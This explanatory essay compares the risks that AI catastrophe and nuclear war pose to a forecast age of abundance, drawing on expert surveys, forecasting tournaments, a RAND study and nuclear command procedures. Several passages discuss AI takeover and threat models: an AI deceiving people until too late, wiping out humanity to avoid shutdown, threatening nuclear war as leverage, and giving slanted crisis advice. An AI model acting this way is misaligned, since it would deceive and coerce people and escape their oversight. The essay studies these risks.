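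Events of that size would not prevent an age of abundance. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the experts' median forecast for 2031, if AI advances rapidly, was $70 billion, or roughly 0.2% of American GDP. Even an attack that blacked out several countries would probably only delay abundance, because the factories and the people who run them would still be there. An engineered pandemic could delay it by years or decades or, in the extreme case, prevent it by killing everyone.

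### Seizure of power by a small group

Even the harshest rulers have needed soldiers, police, officials and workers, and some governments have fallen when those people refused to obey. AI that could do their jobs would remove that check. A few people in control of the most capable systems, whether in a company, an army or a government, could use them to watch opponents, sway elections or disable a rival's forces. Once in power, they would not need other people's labour or taxes, and their AI systems would not strike or defect.

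Solving alignment would not prevent someone from using AI to stage a coup, and might make it easier, because a person planning a coup would want an AI that reliably obeys its owners. Other safeguards would be needed, such as laws, inspections, or rules that stop any one person from giving secret instructions to a powerful model.

The best available forecasts are indirect. The Economist Intelligence Unit classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian and the other eight as democracies. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of those democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the median expert expected little change. Some of that 25% must come from ordinary politics, since elected leaders have dismantled democracies without advanced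 AI. The question also would not count a seizure of power that left elections and courts formally in place.

Abundance could survive a seizure of power intact. The new rulers might even be generous, because with enough robots they would give up little by sharing. But everyone else would live on whatever the rulers chose to give them, perhaps permanently.

### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without a coup or a rebellion. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that waits for human managers, and armies and governments face similar pressure from their rivals. People check the AI's recommendations at first, but as the systems get better and faster, checking takes more effort and seems to achieve less, so people approve decisions they no longer understand. Governments would also have less need for citizens as workers, soldiers and taxpayers,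 and so less reason to listen to them.

David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, told the L.A. Times that people already delegate life-or-death decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thinks the complete disempowerment and extinction of humanity could be more likely than not, and that it could happen quickly through a rogue AI, or gradually.

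The obvious objection to the argument about gradual disempowerment is that people have always delegated work, to pilots and central bankers for example, without losing control. They can replace a bad pilot or banker because they can tell roughly how well the job is going and somebody else can do it. The argument depends on both conditions failing across most of the economy at once, which has no precedent.

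This pathway is the closest to the future that Musk says he expects and that Minton Beddoes found unappealing. Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND told The Debrief that, for him, the existential risk of AI could be that people give up meaningful activity and lose their connection to one another, even if nobody dies. There is also a material danger, because if the systems running the economy slowly stopped serving human needs, people might be too dependent on them to object.

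### Abundance that few people share

In reply to Musk's forecast, the investor Vinod Khosla wrote that money will be irrelevant in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance", as Lichtenberg reports in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (2026). Khosla is as optimistic as Musk about the technology. He argues that AI can replace human brains, whereas computers and the internet helped people use theirs, so AI could take over most jobs in fields such as medicine, law and retail. Wages would fall, income would go to the people who own the AI, and a small elite could thrive while everyone else struggled.

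Musk expects prices to fall too, but that helps only if somebody makes the goods. Robot owners have no commercial reason to build homes for people who cannot pay for them, however cheaply the robots could do it. Land and electricity would also stay scarce. So people without wages would need some other income, such as the universal basic income that Khosla favours.

Unlike the other dangers, a failure to share the wealth has a well-understood remedy. Governments already tax and redistribute, and a country several times richer could afford to redistribute much more. But this requires a government that answers to people who no longer have any economic power. If a small group had seized control, or humans had already gradually lost their influence, a temporary failure to share could become permanent.

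### What researchers inside the field expect

In his first lecture, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He has no model for calculating the probability and calls any figure a subjective opinion. If developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could, he would put the chance at roughly even. He hopes the actual chance is much lower because he doesn't expect them to do that, but he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic government action.

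He had been more specific in September, when he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae, citing Gizmodo. By November he put the chance of AI causing a sustained acceleration in its own development at about two-thirds, up from a half. Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. Christiano said that three researchers from METR, which tests AI models, spent weeks at Anthropic looking at private data and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results.

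Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on 9 September that AI "could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade, close to the low end of Musk's earlier estimate of 10 to 20%. He later clarified that he considers the risk from present models low and is worried about superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement, as Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports. Hubinger's figure is for extinction, while Christiano's is for a takeover that some people might survive, so the two aren't directly comparable.

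Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has said that a 10% risk of extinction within ten years is a not unreasonable estimate. The AI researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible near-term way for AI to wipe out humanity, but he expects it to worsen the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. The Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, because a superintelligent system would run into many physical limits and researchers would have several chances to intervene before it overcame them.

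People who work on AI safety may exaggerate the risk, since alarm helps their organisations raise money, but they have also spent the most time studying how AI models fail. It is therefore unclear how much weight to give their estimates, which is a reason to ask a wider group.

### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey, and 2,778 did. The group asked them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5%, though it was 10% for one version of the question, according to the group's *FAQ*.

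Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among those who declined to take the survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined because the questions' framing promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. If other sceptics stayed away for the same reason, the median is too high. AI Impacts replies that every respondent considered outcomes like extinction in two separate questions, and that four different wordings produced similar answers. This is evidence against loaded wording, but it doesn't address whether sceptics were less likely to respond.

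For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Only 3% gave an answer about existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use worried 11% most, misinformation 9%, jobs 7%, and inequality and the concentration of power about 4% each. About 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

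O'Donovan and colleagues take the 3% as a sign that existential risk gets too much attention. The figure is good evidence about researchers' priorities but poor evidence about probabilities, because someone could believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The responses also date from June and July 2024, long before agents broke into other companies' systems, and the analysis includes only about 4% of the people the team contacted.

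The newest probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel. They are for AI causing a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people, dies within five years. The table gives the expert medians for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

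| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Musk's timetable is at least as fast as the rapid scenario, so for anyone who accepts it, the second row applies, with a risk of between 1% and 5% by 2036. The panel finished on 10 June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. Its question also didn't cover a takeover that killed few people, a dictatorship, or an abundance that only the rich enjoyed.

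These medians don't show how deeply people disagree. For an older study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put the chance at 0.12%.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

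In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, published a study with an engineer and a mathematician. It examined whether an AI attack on humanity could succeed, not how likely one was. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They did not count the collapse of civilisation, because they wanted to know whether AI could kill everyone. Vermeer describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

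**Nuclear weapons.** The team considered AI that governments had given a role in nuclear decisions, AI that deceived the people who make those decisions, and AI that gained control of the weapons without permission. They found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if AI launched every warhead in the world.

**Pathogens.** Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave enough survivors to revive the species. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread it worldwide. The AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and did not rule it out.

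**Geoengineering.** Ordinary carbon emissions would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. The team concluded that making and releasing enough of them would be an extinction threat, with or without AI. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team was unsure what AI would add.

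The original hypothesis therefore did not fully hold, although Vermeer calls each scenario immensely challenging and says that none could happen by accident. To succeed, an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people until it was too late, and the ability to keep operating without human maintenance. He thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. According to the report, an attacker could also combine methods, so that each would have less to accomplish.

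Vermeer opposes halting AI development over such an uncertain danger. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic surveillance, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, and research on AI safety. He considers nuclear war and pandemics more tangible dangers than an AI that wipes out humanity. This is his own view, as the study did not estimate the probability of any of these dangers.

### Would AI need to kill everyone?

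Critics of the RAND study reply that an AI which had taken control would not need to kill everyone at once, which conquerors rarely do. In May 1940 German bombers killed roughly 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and threatened another city. Most of the Dutch army, which was already losing, surrendered within hours. An AI might likewise need only to show that resistance was hopeless, and could then decide over years or centuries what to do with the people it ruled.

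The reply changes the test from whether AI could cause immediate extinction to whether people could ever regain control. The isolated communities that might survive a pandemic matter much less under the second test, because an AI that ran the rest of the world could take its time finding them. But the critics also need to explain how an AI would gain control in the first place, since taking over every major government might be as hard as anything RAND studied.

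RAND's requirements also look easier to meet in the world Musk describes. A present-day AI that killed its human maintainers would soon lose its power supply and then its chips. In an age of abundance, humanoid robots would run the power stations and build the factories, which would meet two of RAND's requirements by giving an AI control over physical systems and a way to survive without people.

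Nuclear war and AI should also be judged by the same standard. According to the study's findings, nuclear war is not an extinction threat either. If a war that kills hundreds of millions is serious enough to worry about, so is an AI catastrophe that kills as many and leaves survivors.

An AI beyond human control could cause a nuclear war. It would have a strong reason not to while it still depended on the chip plants and power grids that a war would destroy. It might gain more by threatening war, because governments that believed it could launch their weapons might do as it asked. These reasons offer less protection against an AI that didn't care about its own survival, or one following the orders of a person who wanted a war.

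The restraint would weaken further once robots could keep the AI running. The limits on today's arsenals might not last either. Edward Geist of RAND told The Debrief that a country could build an arsenal plausibly capable of causing human extinction "if it really wanted to".

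## Which danger is larger when both are measured the same way?

For anyone who expects superintelligence within ten years, AI poses a larger danger of permanent loss than nuclear war, probably by a wide margin. The two are much closer as causes of delay, and modest changes in the assumptions can change which is larger. Nuclear war is clearly the larger danger only over the next few years, or for people who doubt that AI will advance much, and those people have little reason to expect an age of abundance by 2036.

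### A tournament that covered both risks

Most estimates of the two dangers come from different people who answered different questions. The one large exception is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. Participants made forecasts, shared them in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and tried to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) published the main results as *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

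The table gives the median final forecasts, from summaries by the Forecasting Research Institute and by Rose Hadshar, who helped write up the AI results. "Mass death" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. That threshold is eighty times the one for a nuclear catastrophe in the 2024 survey. "Extinction" includes the population falling below 5,000.

| Outcome and cause | Superforecasters: by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Specialists: by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
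|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass death, nuclear | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Mass death, AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, nuclear | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Extinction, AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The ranking depends on the date and the severity of the outcome. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were fifty times as likely as AI to cause mass death by 2030, but less than twice as likely by 2100. Specialists thought AI was the more likely cause of mass death by 2050. Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction by 2100.

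Dividing each group's extinction figure by its mass death figure shows roughly how likely the group thought it was that a disaster would cause human extinction. For nuclear war by 2100, this is about 2% among superforecasters and 7% among specialists. For AI, it is 18% and 25%. Forecasters pointed out that a nuclear war would probably spare much of the Southern Hemisphere and remote islands, while some thought an AI might have reasons to wipe out humanity, for example to stop people from shutting it down.

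The superforecasters' columns allow a cleaner comparison because the same 88 people answered all four questions. The specialists' columns combine 13 nuclear experts with about 30 AI experts, and people who choose to work on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The nuclear experts do not seem to have exaggerated the nuclear risk, since 45 experts from other fields also gave a median of 8% for nuclear mass death by 2100.

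When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they had $50 billion to allocate in an imagined world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Hadshar suggests that they thought current spending on AI risk was too low.

### Why four months of argument changed so few minds

The organisers offered participants money for persuading others, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Karger and colleagues would find this puzzling if the participants had weighed evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else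 was.

Some participants gave more ordinary reasons in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then their memory of the details had faded. Another suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn.

The results may also depend on who took part and who stayed. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a leading threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease, which suggests that their general outlook on danger influenced their answers, along with the arguments about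 each threat.

Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best were less worried. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the whole group. But the top fifth was only five people, and superforecasters may have scored well partly because they belong to a small community and already know one another's views.

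### What has happened since 2022

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of doing so that early, and specialists had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across that contest and three standard tests of AI models, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%.

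That does not show that the specialists are right about extinction. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. Participants' accuracy on these questions did not correlate with their views on long-run risk.

The surprises do weaken one reason for thinking AI is safer than nuclear war, namely doubt that advanced AI would arrive in time to matter. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and specialists gave 9%. That deadline is still four years away, but OpenAI had already announced an "AGI era" by September 2026.

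After the tournament, the organisers asked what would follow if AGI, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. The organisers did not ask the same question about mass death, but the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI would only need to double to exceed their 4% for nuclear war. Musk's forecast assumes AI at least as capable as AGI, arriving decades before 2070. Someone who shares that forecast cannot consistently adopt the superforecasters' ranking, because their estimates average over many futures in which such AI never arrives.

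### Ord's estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known individual estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. His estimate for nuclear war is close to the superforecasters', although they counted only extinction. They disagree much more about AI, where his estimate is about 26 times theirs.

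Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If the nuclear figure were three times higher and the AI figure three times lower, the AI risk would be 11 times the nuclear risk instead of 100 times. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether anyone can be that precise and notes that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. He mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future as separate threats, so his total for AI may be higher than 1 in 10.

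Ord has not published new numbers. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, he said that nuclear risk had gone up and that the changes in AI were mixed, but that none of his estimates had moved far. Russia had invaded Ukraine, New START was approaching its end, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn. He had not rated nuclear war higher in 2020 partly because he knew of no scientific mechanism by which existing arsenals could cause extinction, and no solid account of how they could end civilisation for good. By the time of the talk, he expected the arsenals to grow.

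On AI, he was encouraged that governments had begun to take an interest, but worried about the race between the largest technology companies. He also took some comfort that language models, unlike earlier game-playing systems, were not inherently agents. That is less reassuring now that companies run language models as agents in large numbers.

### A calculation that makes nuclear extinction almost impossible

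In 2024, Vasco Grilo, a contractor for a charity that works on feeding people after global disasters, used a four-step calculation to reach a far lower figure for nuclear war.

1. **Nuclear use.** Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 29% chance that somebody would detonate a nuclear weapon in war before 2050. Over 26 years, that is 1.31% a year.
2. **Global food shortage.** Grilo simulated a million possible wars, varying the number of weapons, the share aimed at cities and the soot per kiloton. In 4.22% of them the soot exceeded about 84 million tonnes, beyond which even equal sharing could not feed everyone adequately.
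3. **Extinction.** He put the chance that such a shortage would wipe out humanity at one in a million.
4. **History.** From the death tolls of past wars, he estimated the annual chance that any war would cause extinction at 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴. He then took the geometric mean of this and his own result, which means multiplying the two and taking the square root.

Multiplying the first three steps gives 0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001, or about one in 1.8 billion a year. The fourth step lowers that to about one in 170 billion. Grilo put the annual chance of extinction from AI at one in 100,000, about 1.7 million times higher than the final nuclear estimate.

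The first input looks, if anything, too high. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030, or about 0.5% a year. The experts in the 2024 survey gave only a 1% chance of a deliberate detonation by 2030.

The second is reasonable for a worldwide shortage but not for famine in general. If food trade stopped, about 10 million tonnes of soot could leave some countries short. Grilo also based his range for soot on only two estimates, from the Toon and Reisner groups. Even so, multiplying the probabilities of the first two steps gives about a 0.055% chance of a worldwide shortage each year. Up to this point, Grilo roughly agrees with the tournament's superforecasters, who put the annual risk of mass death from nuclear weapons at 0.052%.

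They differ at the third step. Grilo put the chance of extinction during the worst famine in history at one in a million. That figure is the chance that a mammal species dies out in an average year, based on a typical species lifespan of about a million years. A critic pointed out that if humans faced that risk in any ordinary year, the famine would add nothing to it. Grilo replied that people are normally much safer than other mammals, and that a famine would only raise their risk to the usual level for mammals. That guess is coherent, but the fossil record cannot confirm it. Luke Oman's guess for the worst nuclear winter was 10 to 100 times higher than Grilo's, and the superforecasters' figures imply a roughly one in fifty chance of extinction after a war that killed a tenth of humanity.

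The averaging step lowers the estimate almost as much. A geometric mean gives great influence to tiny numbers, which makes it a poor way to handle doubt about which method is right. Suppose someone is 90% sure the annual risk is zero and 10% sure it is one in 100,000. Their overall estimate should be one in a million, nearly 170,000 times Grilo's result. To reach his figure, they would have to give the higher estimate less than a one in 1.6 million chance of being correct. Past wars are also weak evidence here, since only one involved nuclear weapons, and only two bombs were used in it.

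Grilo's AI figure starts from the annual extinction risk implied by the same mammal lifespan, which he multiplied by ten as a matter of judgement. He did not average it with any historical record. The result, about one in 100,000 a year, happens to match the annual risk implied by the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2050. The next table keeps the AI figure fixed and changes only the nuclear one.

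| Nuclear estimate | Annual chance of extinction | AI risk as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|
| Grilo's result | 1 in 170 billion | 1.7 million |
| Without the historical average | 1 in 1.8 billion | 18,000 |
| Without it, and with Oman's highest guess for extinction | 1 in 18 million | 180 |
| Superforecasters' median to 2050 | 1 in 280,000 | 3 |

AI stays ahead in every row, but its lead shrinks from a factor of more than a million to a factor of three. Grilo's ranking is therefore far more believable than his margin. The calculation also leaves out the indirect effects of a nuclear war, such as lasting dictatorship, which Carl Shulman considers a larger danger than the direct effects.

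### A common measure

Extinction is too narrow a test for Musk's forecast, because a war could stop abundance from arriving while billions of people survived. A better measure has three parts:

- *p*, the chance that the event happens in the next ten years
- *s*, the share of such events that stop AI development for years
- *r*, the share of those from which the good future never returns

The chance of derailment of any kind is *p* × *s*, and the chance of permanent loss is *p* × *s* × *r*. For nuclear war, the experts' median estimate of *p* is 2.5%. Nobody has measured *s* or *r*. A reasonable starting value for *s* is 40%, because roughly that share of nuclear risk comes from the Russia–NATO and China–US rivalries, whose wars would do the most harm to the AI industry. The values for *r* below are guesses.

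For AI, *s* has to mean the share of catastrophes that keep abundance from people, because rogue AI systems might keep every data centre running. The table assumes that all AI catastrophes keep abundance from people and that half are permanent. A takeover usually would be permanent, but an engineered pandemic that left people in charge might not be.

| | Mild assumptions | Middle | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
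| Share of nuclear catastrophes that stop AI development (*s*) | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Share of those with no return (*r*) | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that nuclear war derails abundance | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Chance that nuclear war prevents it permanently | 0.005% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| AI risk below which nuclear war ranks first for delay | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| AI risk below which it ranks first for permanent loss | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

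Under the middle assumptions, nuclear war is the main cause of delay if the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years is below 1%. It is the main cause of permanent loss only if that chance is below 0.2%.

The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel imply a 1% to 5% risk of AI catastrophe by 2036 if AI advances rapidly. At that level of risk, AI is as likely as nuclear war, or somewhat more likely, to delay abundance, and 5 to 25 times as likely to prevent it permanently. If AI advances slowly, the panel's experts put the risk at only 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. Nuclear war would then probably be the more likely cause of delay, and might also be the more likely cause of permanent loss.

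Superforecasters give lower probabilities for both dangers, but their figures lead to a similar result. Their 0.5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe over ten years becomes a 0.2% chance of delay and a 0.02% chance of permanent loss. If the AI risk they expected between 2030 and 2050 is spread evenly, about 0.2 percentage points of it fall before the end of 2036. The two dangers are then about equally likely to cause delay, but AI is about five times as likely to cause permanent loss. An even spread probably overstates the AI risk in the early years, since the superforecasters expected it to grow.

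These thresholds rise in proportion to *p*. For the quarter of nuclear experts whose estimates imply a ten-year risk of nearly 10% or more, they are at least four times higher. But with *p* at 2.5%, the chance of permanent loss from nuclear war cannot exceed 2.5%, even if every such war ended civilisation for good. Anyone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe above 5%, and thinks half of such catastrophes would be irreversible, must therefore rank AI first for permanent loss, whatever they believe about recovery from nuclear war.

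The measure counts a five-year halt and a fifty-year halt equally. This understates the danger of a large nuclear war, which could set industry back for decades. The measure also leaves out conventional wars, such as one over Taiwan.

### Musk's own figures

Musk's estimate fits the ten-year window unusually well. He told Ted Cruz there was a 10 to 20% chance of annihilation by robots "in five to ten years", the journalist Damian Reilly reports. A few months earlier, he had given the same range for the vaguer outcome that AI "goes bad", according to *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance that AI ‘goes bad’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

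Humanity cannot recover from annihilation, so both *s* and *r* are 100% for this event. Using Musk's lower figure, AI has a 10% chance of permanently preventing abundance. Under the middle assumptions, nuclear war has a 0.1% chance, one hundredth of AI's. AI is also more likely to delay abundance, with a 10% chance compared with 1% for nuclear war. Even if every nuclear catastrophe permanently stopped AI development, the chance of such a catastrophe over ten years would have to be four times the experts' median for the two dangers to be equal.

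Nuclear war would be the main threat only if Musk lowered his 10% estimate for AI catastrophe to below 1% if he is concerned about a delay to abundance, or below 0.1% if he is concerned about its permanent loss. He may have had a figure that low in mind when he called the AI risk "not zero" in July. If he didn't, AI catastrophe is the larger danger by his own numbers, but the only explicit exception he made was for nuclear war.

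A sceptic about AI can consistently rank nuclear war as the larger danger. Yann LeCun, who founded the AI company AMI Labs, thinks that doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. But he is comparing the end of humanity with a war that most of humanity might survive. If the chance of AI doom were 0.5% and that of a nuclear catastrophe 2.5%, he would be right. But if one in 25 nuclear catastrophes caused a permanent loss, AI would still be five times as likely to cause one. Nuclear war would then rank first for permanent loss only if AI doom were more than 25 times less likely than a nuclear catastrophe.

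### Can the two risks be compared at all?

Nuclear forecasters can draw on eighty years of crises, known arsenals and two bombed cities, while nobody has ever observed an AI takeover. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments cannot usefully rely on forecasts of extinction from AI. Estimates can also depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as "1 in so many" instead of as a percentage, the answers fell about a millionfold, though nobody has run that test on the experts.

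Ranking threats by uncertain estimates also introduces a bias. Suppose that nuclear war and AI each have a true risk of 1%, and that estimates are too high or too low, with equal probability, by a factor of two for nuclear war and ten for AI. AI will rank first half the time, and whenever it does, its estimate will be 10%, ten times too high. A high estimate at the top of a ranking therefore partly reflects uncertainty, and readers should discount it.

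Nobody knows how much to discount the AI estimates, but we can calculate how large a discount would change the ranking. Dividing Musk's 10% by ten would make AI and nuclear war equal as causes of delay, while AI's risk of permanent loss would still be ten times that of nuclear war. The nuclear estimates are also uncertain. Teams in the tournament found that their choice of historical starting point could change the estimated chance of a nuclear catastrophe tenfold, and the share of nuclear wars that would allow no recovery is as conjectural as anything about AI. There is much better evidence that a nuclear war could happen than there is about what it would permanently destroy. This objection therefore weakens AI's lead on delay more than its lead on permanent loss.

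The risks also overlap. A nuclear war that halted AI development would postpone an AI catastrophe too, but if the probability of such a war is 1%, this would lower a 10% AI risk by at most 0.1 percentage points. The overlap in the other direction could be much larger. If AI were responsible for a fifth of the danger of nuclear war, 0.5 of the 2.5 percentage points of nuclear risk would belong to both totals, and adding the totals would count the same deaths twice. Participants in the tournament listed the effect of transformative AI on nuclear risk among their main uncertainties. The dangers can still be ranked by outcome if each catastrophe is counted only once, but a government working on the higher-ranked danger could not assume that the other would stay the same.

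In an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), introduced in CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat*, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. They expect disruption to spread through global systems in uncertain ways rather than strike as a sudden disaster, and they think it has already begun with disinformation, political polarisation and fake media. They also think that comparing AI with a nuclear attack risks reviving the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

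If they are right, *p* is hard to define for AI, because a gradual decline doesn't happen on a particular date. One solution is to ask about the state of the world in 2036, for instance whether people can still correct the systems that run the economy. A society could recover from most of the harms that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe, so by themselves those harms would count towards delay. But slow harm can also be severe. Nuclear winter, for example, could kill far more people than the bombs. And a gradual loss of human control could be permanent even if few people died, in which case the tournament's questions would not have covered it.

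## Could AI make a nuclear crisis more likely to end in war?

AI could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous, most plausibly by giving leaders false or slanted information in the few minutes they have to decide. A machine that launches missiles on its own is less likely, because leaders want to keep the decision to launch in their own hands and most nuclear-armed governments have promised to keep it under human control. Nobody can yet say how much AI adds to the risk, because armed forces have only begun to use modern AI in work related to their nuclear weapons and keep most of the details secret.

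### From the first warning to the order

In the United States, a warning starts with satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engines, usually within about a minute of launch. Ground radars provide an independent check several minutes later. If officers think the attack may be real, senior commanders brief the president and set out the options, and the president alone decides. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. After the checks and the briefing, the president could have less than ten minutes to decide. Crews can launch land-based missiles within minutes of a valid order, and nobody can recall them after launch. Russia's procedure seems broadly similar, while the smaller nuclear powers keep theirs mostly secret.

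Armed forces have automated parts of this process since the 1960s, according to the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). They could now also use software that learns from examples, or that writes assessments and advice in ordinary language. The table shows where in the process this software could be used.

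| Stage | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Recognise a launch in satellite or radar data | False alarm or missed attack |
| Assessment | Combine intelligence from many sources | Confident summary of weak or forged evidence |
| Advice | Draft options and predict the enemy's reaction | Options that lean towards escalation |
| Order | Pass on the order, or issue it if leaders are dead | Launch that no leader decided on |
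| Delivery | Steer an uncrewed bomber or submarine | Accident with nobody aboard to intervene |

In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command that runs America's nuclear forces, said he wanted AI to help commanders take in information faster, but ruled out letting it make the decisions. That would put AI in the second and third rows of the table but not the fourth.

The closest thing to automated launch is Perimeter, a Soviet Cold War system. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most of the accounts Horowitz reviews, the system would detect a nuclear attack and try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would hand launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to attack. Perimeter involved no AI. It may have been meant partly to stabilise a crisis, because leaders who knew that retaliation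 would follow their deaths had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new Oko warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of missile engines.

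Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would only provoke retaliation. The ground radars had detected nothing, and he knew the satellites were new and unreliable. He also said he had been far from certain. It is unclear how close the world came to war that night, because his superiors might also have noticed the lack of radar confirmation.

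Petrov's most useful contribution was to look beyond the satellite data and consider whether a five-missile attack made sense. Software that only recognises launches in images can't do that, but a modern language model could, and would probably flag such a small attack as odd. The 1983 case is therefore a good argument against relying on a single detector, but a weaker one against all use of AI in warning.

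### Better machines can make people less careful

An AI system for detecting nuclear attacks would have to learn mostly from simulations, because there are hardly any real attacks to learn from. It might fail when it encounters something its designers did not simulate, such as the cloud reflections in 1983. An enemy or a third party could also feed it false signals, hack it, or corrupt its training data.

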